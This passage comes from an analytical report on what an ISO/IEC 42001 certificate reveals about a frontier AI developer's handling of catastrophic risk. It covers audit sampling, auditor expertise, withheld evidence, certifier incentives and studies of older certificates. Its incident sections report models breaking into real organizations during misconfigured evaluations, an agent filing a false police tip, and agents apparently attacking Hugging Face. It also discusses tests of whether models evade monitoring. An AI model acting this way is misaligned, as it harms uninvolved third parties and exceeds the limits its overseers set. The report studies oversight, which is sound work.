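Even then, rare but grave exceptions are hard to find. Sampling is a good way to check whether a process usually works, which is what most management systems need. A furniture factory that inspects 59 of 60 batches has a decent process, and the missed inspection would probably lead to a few defective chairs at worst. An AI developer that reviews 59 of 60 releases would look excellent on average, but the missing review could be for the only model capable of causing mass harm. Senior managers may also have made that decision by phone over a weekend, leaving less paperwork than for any other release.

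### What auditors know about catastrophic risk

Even an auditor who picks the right record has to recognize what is wrong with it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits
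- recent auditing experience, amounting to at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the last five years

The certifier must also make sure that auditors keep their knowledge of AI up to date.

Until the end of 2027, team leaders can count ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of ISO/IEC 42001 ones. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, the draft Japanese edition of ISO/IEC 42006, confirms that date. The exception is practical because few people could have led ISO/IEC 42001 audits when that standard was so new.

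These are reasonable qualifications for auditing a management system. Someone with them should be able to compare a test date with a launch date, identify who approved an exception, and check whether staff tested the released version of the model. The qualifications are much weaker evidence that the person can judge the danger itself, since that ability depends on the kind of risk.

Cyber risk is the closest to what auditors already know. A background in information security should help them examine who can copy the model weights and whether the developer logs access to them. It is less useful for deciding whether a test of the model's hacking ability was hard enough, because an experienced security auditor may never have broken into a network or judged whether an AI system could do so without help.

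The rules do not require auditors to know any biology, even when the audit covers biological risk. In the Company B example, the auditor could confirm that volunteers with the model completed 12 percentage points more of a laboratory exercise than those with only the internet. But the auditor would probably not know whether the exercise resembled the hardest part of making a pathogen, or whether 12 points was worrying. B's biologist could answer either question confidently, and the auditor would have little basis for challenging the answer.

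Loss of control is even harder to assess because specialists disagree about what counts as good evidence. A developer might report that its model never tried to evade monitoring in 500 test runs. An expert would want to know whether the model could tell it was being tested and how hard the testers had tried to provoke bad behavior. An auditor who had spent a year installing customer-service chatbots would satisfy the wording about AI experience, but that work wouldn't have prepared them to ask these questions.

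Beyond these minimum qualifications, the certifier must define the knowledge its team needs for the client's "technical area", meaning the field of AI, its application, or both. Each auditor must know about the risks of the client's business sector. The team as a whole must know about risk management and impact assessment, and must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harm people back to the part of the management system responsible. A conscientious certifier could conclude that auditing a frontier developer requires knowledge of biological weapons and loss of control. However, the examples of technical areas are fields like image recognition and fraud detection, and a certifier that classified its client under "natural language processing" could assemble a team without either kind of knowledge.

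Technical experts are the obvious way to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to have access to the expertise its work needs, and lets it add technical experts to an audit. An expert can advise on preparation, planning or the audit itself, but must work under an auditor's direction and may not act as an auditor. The certifier and the client must agree on the expert's role beforehand.

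At Company B, a biosecurity specialist could have read the test design and told the auditor that the volunteers had skipped the steps where novices usually fail. The auditor could then have argued that B's risk assessment didn't produce "valid" results, as Clause 6.1.2 requires. Without the specialist, the auditor would have seen only a completed test and a signature. Even with the specialist, the auditor would have had no requirement to cite against the threshold itself.

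ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits outsourcing, so the certifier can't delegate the whole question to a specialist laboratory. It can contract with individual experts, including employees of other organizations, who must disclose any relationship with the developer. Suitable experts may be hard to find because few people understand both frontier models and biological weapons, and some of them probably already work for or advise the developers.

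It is also not clear whether a technical expert's time counts toward the required audit time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes technical experts from the official duration of the audit, while ISO/IEC 42006 describes the times in Annex A as covering the audit team and "potential technical experts on site". If the expert's days count toward the total, two days with a biologist mean two fewer with an auditor, which gives a certifier some reason not to use an expert. A reader who has the audit report can check whether an expert took part, because the report must identify the team members and anyone who accompanied them.

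### Information the developer withholds

If a developer declares some information too sensitive for the auditors to see, the certifier decides whether it can audit the management system "adequately" without that information (ISO/IEC 42006, Clause 8.4.2).

Some secrecy is justified. A developer would be irresponsible to email the full results of testing a model for biological-weapons risks, or the details of how it protects its model weights, to every auditor who asked. But these files are often the best evidence of whether a safeguard works.

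Suppose a developer withholds the results of its biological test and gives the auditor a one-page summary stating that the model scored below the threshold. The auditor can confirm that the summary exists and that the head of safety signed it before the launch. If the full results show that the testers stopped halfway through, or that two of the five expert reviewers disagreed with the conclusion, the auditor won't know. The audit has almost no chance of detecting that kind of failure, no matter how many summaries the auditor reads.

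The clause doesn't define "adequately", so the certifier has to decide how much missing evidence is too much, and two honest certifiers could decide differently. A certifier that decides too much is missing delays the audit and may lose the client. If it goes ahead instead, it can point out that it has seen the procedure, the signatures and everything else on its list.

There are options between full disclosure and a one-page summary. The clause also requires the certifier and the client to agree on safeguards for protected information. An auditor could read the results on the developer's premises without taking copies, or the developer could remove the dangerous steps and leave in the scores, methods and dissenting comments. A technical expert trusted by both sides could read the complete file and tell the auditor whether the summary was fair. These arrangements take some effort, but a developer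 that can safely give its own staff access to the results should be able to manage a visit by one outsider.

A similar problem arises when the auditors work remotely. ISO/IEC 42006 allows this if the certifier first analyzes the risks, and the audit report must make clear which activities were remote. For a company whose records are all online, a video call may work just as well as a visit. But the auditor sees what the developer chooses to share on screen and has less chance to talk to an engineer in the corridor. Even on site, a guide from the developer may witness the audit on its behalf, and an engineer with doubts about a launch may not want to mention them in front of a colleague.

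A customer who learns that the developer withheld material from the auditors should also ask what they examined instead. The developer can answer without revealing the sensitive material.

### Who chooses and pays the certifier

The developer chooses and pays its certifier, and can switch to another next time. A certifier that finds serious problems may therefore lose a well-known client that it could otherwise have kept for years. Even an honest auditor who has to decide whether a failure is major or minor may lean towards the answer that causes less trouble.

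The rules have several safeguards against this besides the separate decision-maker and the bans on advising clients and performing their internal audits. If a consultancy with ties to the certifier has advised the client, the recognized precaution is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. The same wait applies to an individual auditor who has worked as the client's consultant.

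The certifier must also show that commercial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, and consult interested parties about threats to that impartiality. Its insurance has to be in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could make a careless audit of a very large developer expensive. A certifier that breaks the rules risks losing its accreditation, which would give its other clients a reason to leave.

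These safeguards deal well with obvious conflicts, such as an auditor assessing work they advised on, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists finances among the possible sources of threats to impartiality, but its section on impartiality doesn't require clients to change certifiers after a set number of years. The separate decision-maker works for the same company as the auditors and depends on the same fees.

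*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that shows how much the payment arrangement can matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest with the old one. Under the new system, each plant had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited a random selection of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

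Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference held for audit firms that worked under both systems, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

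The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' reports can depend on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. It is weaker evidence about how accurate ISO/IEC 42001 audits are, because the circumstances differ. Plants in Gujarat had to be audited and faced possible penalties from the regulator, while AI developers usually seek certification voluntarily. An international certifier also has a reputation to protect in many countries and is overseen by an accreditation body. The gap between 7% and 59% therefore doesn't show that certifiers miss a similar share of failures at AI developers.

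In other ways, the problem could be worse for AI. Pollution can be measured again, so engineers in Gujarat could go back after an audit and expose a false report. An AI auditor who is too lenient may only have accepted a weak explanation or called a major failure minor, and a second auditor might not be able to prove that this was wrong. Accreditation bodies sometimes send people to watch an audit, but the auditors know they are being watched.

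The researchers also changed several things at once, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. Certification could still copy some of these changes. Developers could pay into a common fund and be assigned certifiers at random, or an accreditation body could have a second team repeat part of an audit. Until such changes are made, a reader can ask how long the certifier has worked for the developer, what else it sells to the developer, and whether the accreditation body has watched any of the certifier's AI audits.

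### Combining the estimates

An audit's power is roughly the product of four chances: that the auditors look at the relevant record, that the developer lets them see enough of it, that they recognize the failure, and that they report it. Audit time affects the first chance because it limits the sample size. The percentages below are invented, except for the 17% from the sampling calculation, and apply only to failures within the certified scope. The last column shows how likely someone should think a failure is after a clean result, if they thought it 50% likely before the audit.

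| Failure | Auditors look | They see enough | They recognize it | They report it | Power of the audit | Chance of failure after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release procedure names no approver | 95% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 12% |
| One of 60 releases bypassed review, with 10 sampled at random | 17% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 11% | 47% |
| The biological test is too weak to reveal the danger | 60% | 50% | 10% | 70% | 2% | 49% |

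Another reader could defend quite different percentages, and the four chances aren't completely independent. For instance, an auditor who knows a lot about biology will also choose better records. But the estimates for the three failures are so far apart that moderate changes wouldn't alter their order. A clean audit is good evidence that the developer has a basic procedure, but it should barely change anyone's opinion of whether the biological test was hard enough.

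The table also shows which improvements would help most. If the auditors chose their sample from the 12 pressured releases and the bypass was among them, the power in the second row would rise from 11% to 54%. More sampling would help little with the biological test, because the auditors would still be unlikely to recognize the problem. If an expert raised the chance of recognizing it to 70% and better access raised the chance of seeing enough evidence to 90%, the power would rise from 2% to about 26%. A developer that wants its certificate to be better evidence of how it governs catastrophic risk could therefore start by asking its certifier to bring a specialist and letting the specialist read the full test results.

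## Comparing certificates with outcomes

Outsiders can only estimate how much an audit would have caught, but they can sometimes measure how organizations behave after certification. If certified developers had fewer serious failures than similar uncertified developers, that would be better evidence than any reading of the standard. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for AI. Researchers have made it for older certificates in quality, environmental management and workplace safety, with mixed results that lean towards a modest benefit.

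### Studies of ISO/IEC 42001 itself

I found no study comparing incidents at developers with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. One may exist, but most published work on the standard covers other topics.

Muhammad and colleagues cite two empirical studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organizations implemented the standard. Companies seek certificates partly to gain reputation and trust, and a developer could gain both without becoming less likely to release a dangerous model. Resilience is closer to safety, but keeping a warehouse running through a disruption is a very different problem from deciding whether a model helps people make pathogens.

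*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a way to add a security diagnosis to audit findings for AI systems that control physical machines, and tries it on the Cruise robotaxi incident of October 2023, in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian. The method leaves the audit's conformity finding unchanged and records the diagnosis separately, because a conformity finding doesn't certify that the deployed system is safe. The method could help an auditor think of better questions. The paper can't show that certification prevents such incidents, because it doesn't compare certified companies with others and the incident happened two months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

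A proper comparison would be hard today. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the first of them announced their certificates in late 2024, and the certificates cover different parts of each company. Developers also have much choice over what they disclose, so a count of public incidents would partly measure how open each developer is.

### Studies of older certificates

Certifiers audit older management-system standards in much the same way, and some of these have existed long enough for researchers to study outcomes. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examines ISO 9001, the quality standard. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examines ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. OHSAS 18001 covered workplace health and safety and was the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards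 indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001 in the United States, and *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) examines it in Spain.

| Study | Certificate and sample | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Toffel | ISO 9001; nearly 1,000 companies in California | Matched companies that did not adopt the standard | Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not |
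| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001; 3,709 US facilities, 151 of them certified | The other facilities, with a correction for which ones join | About 7 percentage points less time out of compliance with clean-air rules |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | OHSAS 18001; US workplaces, 1995 to 2016 | Matched workplaces, before and after certification | 20% fewer injury and illness cases |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | OHSAS 18001; 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified | The other firms in the same survey, with adjustments for sector and size | Slightly fewer minor accidents, but a higher average rate of fatal ones |

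ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so the slight fall in injuries that Levine and Toffel found suggests that orderly management can have benefits beyond the standard's official subject. Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 might hope for the same. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were also less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster. But injury costs didn't fall with the injury rate. The companies may have prevented cheap injuries and not expensive ones, although the costs of a few bad accidents also vary a lot by chance.

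The result for ISO 14001 is more substantial. Seven percentage points amounts to about 25 fewer days a year on which a facility breaks clean-air rules. Facilities don't have to show that their compliance has improved to keep their certificates, so the improvement wasn't simply a condition of certification. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system helps companies that break rules out of ignorance, while outside audits discourage deliberate shirking. They interviewed only three plant managers and nine regulators, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

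Other research on ISO 14001 is less consistent. Potoski and Prakash's companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones also reduced their pollution more. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no relationship between the certificate and environmental performance. These mixed results are a reason to be wary of relying on any one of these papers.

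The American facilities had to meet clean-air rules set by law, and government inspectors could catch violations. The certificate seems to have helped the facilities comply with those rules. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that it would work as well if the law were weaker. A frontier developer, however, may have written its most important limits on catastrophic AI risk itself. If those limits are lax, complying with them better does little to reduce the risk.

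### Selection and effect

Certified organizations can be safer than others for two reasons. Safer organizations may be more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call selection. Or the work of getting and keeping the certificate may make an organization safer, which is the effect of certification.

Viswanathan and colleagues found both. Workplaces that went on to seek OHSAS 18001 certificates already had fewer injuries than comparable workplaces. According to the certifier Bureau Veritas's summary, *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard in the following two years, or 36% lower if the case was serious enough to keep someone off work.

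To estimate the effect separately, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how much each group changed. Suppose yearly injuries fall from 10 to 7 at a certified plant and from 10 to 9 at its uncertified match. Injuries at the certified plant would probably have fallen by 1 anyway, so the estimated effect is 2 fewer injuries a year. This method removes the effect of any difference between the plants that stays constant over time. The estimate can still be wrong if, for example, a new manager applies for the certificate and replaces the dangerous machines in the same year, because it would then include the effect of replacing the machines.

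The data are unusually good. According to LRQA's podcast *The Future in Focus*, ten certification bodies gave the researchers the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 certifications. The injury figures come from a US government survey that private employers are legally required to answer. Bureau Veritas and LRQA sell certification, so they have an interest in publicizing a favorable result, but neither produced the injury figures.

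Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is. In Potoski and Prakash's raw data, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of only about 4 days a year. The researchers get their estimate of 25 days by correcting for which facilities join. Their model implies that, without certification, the facilities that joined would have had worse records than the rest. Facilities that were always in compliance or always out of it were the least likely to join, and frequently inspected ones were more likely to. The researchers found better compliance among certified facilities in several other statistical models too, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the correction.

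In Spain, certificates were most common in dangerous industries. About 45% of building firms and 42% of metal firms in the survey held one, compared with 37% of all firms. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think that companies in risky work face more pressure to show that they take safety seriously. This is compatible with the American finding, because builders can seek certificates more often than banks do and the builders that seek them may still be safer than other builders.

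A customer choosing between two suppliers doesn't much care whether the certified one is safer because of certification or because careful companies are more likely to get certified (selection). But a government considering compulsory certification should care a great deal, because once every company has to hold a certificate, holding one no longer distinguishes the companies that were already careful.

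Selection could favor frontier developers with either better or worse governance. Managers who welcome outside scrutiny may be more willing to apply for a certificate, and they may also govern catastrophic risk better. But a developer under public criticism may want a certificate to show its critics, much as Nemati and colleagues suggest that heavy polluters might certify to reduce public pressure and inspections. The most common reason for getting a certificate is probably that a developer has many business customers who ask for one, which has almost nothing to do with whether its threshold for biological weapons is low enough.

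### Symbolic adoption

Some organizations adopt a standard mainly for appearances. They write the procedures, keep the records and pass the audit, while their staff make decisions much as they did before. Researchers call this symbolic adoption and have studied it in companies certified to ISO 14001 (e.g. Ferrón Vílchez, 2016).

In 2011, Aravind and Christmann compared ISO 14001 facilities by how thoroughly they had implemented the standard. Certified facilities as a group did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones; only those that had implemented the standard thoroughly did. This may help explain why studies of the same certificate disagree, since the average result depends on the share of thorough implementers in the sample.

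Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that symbolic adoption also explains the weak results in Spain. They didn't measure how seriously each firm took the standard. Their interpretation fits the data, but so does the possibility that the standard does little even when companies follow it sincerely.

Suppose two developers each have a committee that must approve every launch. One committee meets the evening before each launch and has approved all 40 models it has seen. The other has sent back 4 of 40, and its minutes explain what the teams had to change. If both procedures require only a meeting and a recorded decision, both developers conform, and their records may look equally complete. The committee that has never refused a launch may still affect what is launched, because teams may fix problems before asking for its approval. A customer could ask for an example, since a developer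 that uses its management system should be able to name a launch, a threshold or a safeguard that changed because of it.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

The older studies are mostly about harms that happen often enough to be counted. In the Spanish survey, the average rate of minor accidents was about 240 times the rate of fatal ones.

Researchers would have far fewer catastrophes to count. Suppose certification has no effect, and ten certified developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one over five years is about 61%. If certification halved the yearly risk, that chance would be about 78%. The most likely count is zero in both cases, so a researcher probably couldn't tell whether certification had halved the risk or done nothing.

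Ordinary injuries and catastrophic releases may also have different causes. Better training and a tidier workshop prevent many ordinary injuries. A catastrophic release could come from a single decision by senior managers under pressure from a competitor, or from a test that everybody ran correctly but that was too weak to reveal the danger. A management system can be very good at preventing ordinary injuries without making a catastrophic release less likely.

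In the Spanish data, certified firms had fewer minor accidents per 1,000 employees than uncertified firms (54 against 62) but many more fatal ones (0.586 against 0.046). This doesn't establish that certification made work deadlier, because the survey covered a single period and can't show what changed after certification. The two groups differed significantly on deaths only in mining and manufacturing, and once the researchers took sector and size into account, their overall model for deaths was no longer statistically significant. They also seem to have averaged each firm's own rate. If so, one death at a certified firm with two employees would add about 0.26 to the certified average. The figures do show that a good record on minor accidents doesn't guarantee a good record on deaths.

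There is some evidence that certification helps. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers with the certificate and found that their safety improved. The gains were larger at companies with more complex operations and tighter coupling, meaning that a problem in one part spreads quickly to others. Frontier AI development is complex, and a mistake in one test can affect a release decision the same week, so it's reasonable to think that written procedures help more there than in a simpler company. Small and large failures can also share a cause, such as managers who ignore warnings. But the study measured workplace safety, and nobody has shown that the gains extend to rare disasters.

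### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

In 2026, Anthropic, which had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, had serious failures of oversight. On 30 July, it disclosed that two of its named models and an internal one had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic had announced its certificate in January 2025, so it would still have been in force on the usual three-year cycle.

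Testing a model's hacking ability is a safety measure, because a developer needs to know what the model can do before deciding whether to release it. Here the tests caused the harm they were supposed to help prevent. Any checks made before the evaluations did not stop the models from reaching real organizations, and at least about three months passed between the earliest evaluation and the public disclosure. Anthropic's auditor should ask how much of that time passed before anyone at the company noticed.

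*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic on 31 August, says that the company responded by halting external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. This is good evidence that somebody at Anthropic can stop work even when it is inconvenient. It is weaker evidence about what would happen before an incident, when the danger is still hypothetical and a competitor may be about to launch. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. This would count against the company's corrections if the incident happened after them, but in their favor if it was an old incident that Anthropic found because it had started looking harder.

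*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another case from Anthropic's revised account of incidents involving its agents. Staff had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting a form. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached an investigator.

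The instructions are a small example of the difference between conformity and adequacy. Someone had listed what could go wrong, and an auditor who compared the model's behavior with the list might have found no clear violation, even though the list was too short. An auditor could usefully ask who reviews such lists and whether they test them before giving a model access to the live internet.

It is unclear whether any of this was within the certified scope, because Anthropic's public descriptions of the scope don't mention dangerous-capability tests or internal models. Only the certificate's wording, or an answer from Anthropic or its certifier, Schellman, could settle the question.

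Even if the evaluations were in scope, the incidents alone don't prove a nonconformity. A developer can follow a reasonable procedure and still have an accident, just as a restaurant can keep its fridge at the right temperature and receive a bad delivery. An auditor would need evidence that Anthropic had failed to meet a particular requirement. Several could apply, depending on what went wrong:

| Possible failure | Requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence of a nonconformity |
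|---|---|---|
| Nobody considered that an evaluation could affect real organizations | Clauses 8.2 and 8.4, on carrying out the risk and impact assessments | Assessments that cover the product but leave out the testing, although testing is in scope |
| Staff started an evaluation without the checks that their procedure required | Clause 8.1, on controlling operations | An unsigned approval or a skipped step |
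| An outside company set up the evaluation incorrectly | Clause 8.1, on externally provided processes, and the Annex A controls on suppliers | No agreement about who was responsible for checking the setup |
| Managers fixed the setup but not the reason it was wrong | Clause 10.2, on corrective action | A repeat of the same failure, with no review of whether the earlier fix had worked |

The standard is weaker on notifying victims of an incident. Control A.8.4 calls for a plan to communicate incidents to users of the AI system. An organization that a model breaks into during a test isn't a user, so the developer's duty to notify that organization would have to come from the law or the developer's own procedures.

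There are no known reports that Schellman has suspended, narrowed or withdrawn Anthropic's certificate. This is weak evidence that Schellman did nothing, because certifiers keep most of their dealings with clients confidential and a special audit may leave no public record. Either way, Schellman has to carry out a surveillance audit of Anthropic in 2026 on the usual cycle. A customer can ask Anthropic whether the auditors examined these incidents, whether the evaluations were in scope, and whether the auditors found any nonconformities.

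### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, but it doesn't belong in a comparison of certificates with outcomes because OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains unconfirmed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

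If OpenAI holds a certificate, its date will matter. One website listed OpenAI as certified on 10 June, a month before the attack. If the listing is correct, an auditor approved the management system shortly before a major failure, and the same questions about scope and evidence would apply. If OpenAI received the certificate after the attack, the customer should ask how the auditors assessed the incident.

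Counting such incidents is a poor way to compare certified developers with uncertified ones. The developers with the most capable models run the most dangerous tests, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. A developer that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that never checks.

### A hypothetical calculation

No study shows how much an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should change anyone's mind, so readers can at best make their assumptions explicit. All the percentages below are invented. Suppose that, before seeing a certificate, a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer governs catastrophic risk adequately. Suppose also that 90% of adequate developers and 60% of inadequate ones hold the certificate.

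Out of 100 such developers, 30 are adequate and 27 of those hold the certificate. The other 70 are inadequate, and 42 of those hold it. That makes 69 certified developers, of which 27 are adequate:

27 / (27 + 42) = 0.39

The certificate therefore raises the customer's estimate of the probability that the developer is adequate from 30% to 39%, but the developer is still more likely to be inadequate.

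If specialists reviewed how developers govern catastrophic risk, and 70% of adequate developers and 10% of inadequate ones passed, then 21 adequate and 7 inadequate developers out of the same 100 would pass. A developer that passed would therefore have a 21 in 28, or 75%, chance of being adequate. The review would fail 9 of the 30 adequate developers, more than would lack the certificate, but a pass would still be much better evidence than the certificate because so few inadequate developers would get one. An adequate developer is 1.5 times as likely as an inadequate one to hold the certificate, but would be 7 times as likely to pass the review.

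The customer's starting estimate also matters:

| Chance of adequate governance before any evidence | After seeing the certificate | After a passed review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 44% |
| 30% | 39% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 78% | 94% |

People who disagree about certificates mostly disagree about how many inadequate developers could get one. Someone who regards the certificate as paperwork might put the figure at 85% instead of 60%, in which case a certificate raises the probability that a developer is adequate from 30% to only 31%. Someone who thinks auditors are demanding might put the figure at 30%, in which case a certificate raises that probability from 30% to 56%. For the certificate to be as informative as the review, only about 13% of inadequate developers could hold one. That seems hard to believe because the standard lets developers set their own limits, though that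 figure might be realistic for a narrower question, such as whether the developer has a release procedure at all.

A disclosed incident can be added to the calculation in the same way. If inadequate developers are twice as likely as adequate ones to disclose a serious incident, a disclosure lowers the estimated probability that a certified developer is adequate from 39% to 24%. But if adequate developers have fewer incidents and disclose a larger share of them, these differences could cancel out, leaving the estimate at 39%.

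So far the calculation has ignored who applies. Suppose there are 1,000 developers, of which 300 are adequate, and that 90% of adequate applicants and 60% of inadequate applicants get the certificate. The results depend a great deal on which developers apply:

| Who applies | Chance of adequacy with a certificate | Chance of adequacy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 39% | 10% |
| 20% of adequate and 20% of inadequate developers | 39% | 29% |
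| 40% of adequate and 20% of inadequate developers | 56% | 24% |
| 20% of adequate and 40% of inadequate developers | 24% | 32% |

The last row assumes that developers with problems are the most eager to be seen with a certificate. Holding one is then a slightly bad sign, even though adequate developers are still more likely to pass the audit. Which developers seek certification can therefore matter as much as the quality of the audit, and nobody has measured this selection effect for frontier developers.

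The table also shows why a missing certificate is usually weak evidence. If every developer applied, a developer without a certificate would have failed the audit, and the estimate should drop from 30% to 10%. If only a fifth of developers apply, most of those without a certificate never applied, and the estimate drops by about one percentage point. A developer may not have applied because its customers never asked for a certificate, it chose a different kind of review, or it was too small to spare the staff.

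To learn anything from a missing certificate, a customer needs to ask whether the developer applied and what happened. A developer that applied and failed belongs with the 10%, but outsiders will seldom hear about the failure unless the developer tells them.

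## Choosing further evidence about catastrophic risk governance

A customer who has confirmed a developer's certificate and wants to know more about catastrophic risk can ask for documents, find out whether outside specialists have reviewed the developer, or read reports by evaluators who work inside it. Some of these steps take only an email and others take months, so the customer should first decide which of the seven questions about catastrophic risk governance matter for its decision. A hospital that wants a chatbot to write appointment letters may only need to know how the developer handles incidents, but a government that plans to connect the model to a defense network needs answers to all seven questions.

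The table assumes that the certified scope includes the teams that train and test models. If it doesn't, the second column supports much less.

| Question | What the certificate supports | What it leaves open | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer name the dangerous capabilities it is looking for? | It has a process for assessing foreseeable misuse | Whether the assessment mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | The frontier safety framework and the impact assessment |
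| Does it set thresholds and justify them? | It has criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones | Where the thresholds are, and whether they are low enough | An expert review of adequacy |
| Do tests run before the decisions that depend on them? | It has testing measures and a deployment plan, if its statement of applicability (SoA) includes those controls | Which tests it runs, and whether they came before each launch | A compliance review that samples launches |
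| Who approves release, and who approves internal use? | Designated managers accept the remaining risk | Whether anyone approves internal use | The release procedure, then a compliance review |
| Does it secure the model weights? | It treats the risks it has identified, which may or may not include theft | Who can copy the weights, and how hard it would be to steal them | The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and its SoA, then a security test by outside specialists |
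| Does it act on incidents? | It has a process for correcting failures and their causes | Whether an incident has ever changed a safeguard, a threshold or a launch date | The audit report and corrective action records |
| Can someone stop the work? | Top management has assigned responsibilities | Whether anyone has the authority to halt a project and would use it | Examples of past halts, and an outside reviewer's interviews with staff |

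### Documents the developer already has

The SoA is the easiest to get. The customer should check that its version matches the one on the certificate, then read the developer's reasons for excluding any controls on testing or deployment. The customer can also look for controls that the developer has added beyond those in Annex A, for example on weapons misuse, internal use of new models or theft of the weights. If there are none, the developer may be managing these dangers through its general controls, so the customer should ask which ones. The SoA can't show how well a control works, because a testing control marked "included" could be a two-page checklist or months of work by biologists.

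The audit report takes more effort because the developer will usually want a confidentiality agreement first. This is normal in the technology industry, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, who point out that Anthropic and OpenAI already share some detailed security and compliance material in this way. A customer who gets the report, or can put questions to the developer about it, should find out:

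- which launches the auditors examined, and whether any were internal
- which nonconformities are still open, and what the developer has promised to do about them
- what information the developer withheld from the auditors
- whether a technical expert took part, and in what field

These answers show how thoroughly the auditors looked. Getting the audit report mainly takes lawyers' time, and the confidentiality agreement will probably stop the customer from telling anyone else about a worrying finding. The report also can't include any failure the auditors missed. If a developer refuses to share it with a small customer, that is only weak evidence of a problem, because many companies would refuse.

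### Reviews of compliance with the developer's own framework

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit may not cover the developer's frontier safety framework, because the developer can keep the framework outside its management system. In a third-party compliance review, an outside reviewer identifies the commitments in the framework and checks whether the developer keeps them. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, and Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

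The reviewer first has to break each commitment into controls they can check. For example, a developer may commit in its framework to keeping the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break this commitment into five controls, including naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls and records whether the developer has implemented each one.

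The reviewer can draw on four kinds of sources: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Each would reveal something different about Company D, which launched a model on 12 May without the required signature. An organization chart (structural) would show only that the head of safety approves releases. Approval emails (procedural) would show that no approval came before 12 May. In an interview (operational), the engineer might explain why nobody waited. System logs (technical) could show that Company D's staff had been using the model for weeks before the launch.

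Reviews can therefore differ greatly in value. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads only structural sources, at a time the developer chooses. The developer announces that a review took place and doesn't have to delay anything, whatever the reviewer finds. That could be weaker evidence than the certificate, since certification auditors at least have to look at what people do and come back on a schedule. In the "more ambitious" version, an accounting firm and a firm that evaluates AI models work together to read internal documents and interview staff every 12 months. The developer publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. Using both firms helps because large accounting firms know how to do compliance reviews and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI, while evaluation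 firms understand the models but have not done this kind of review.

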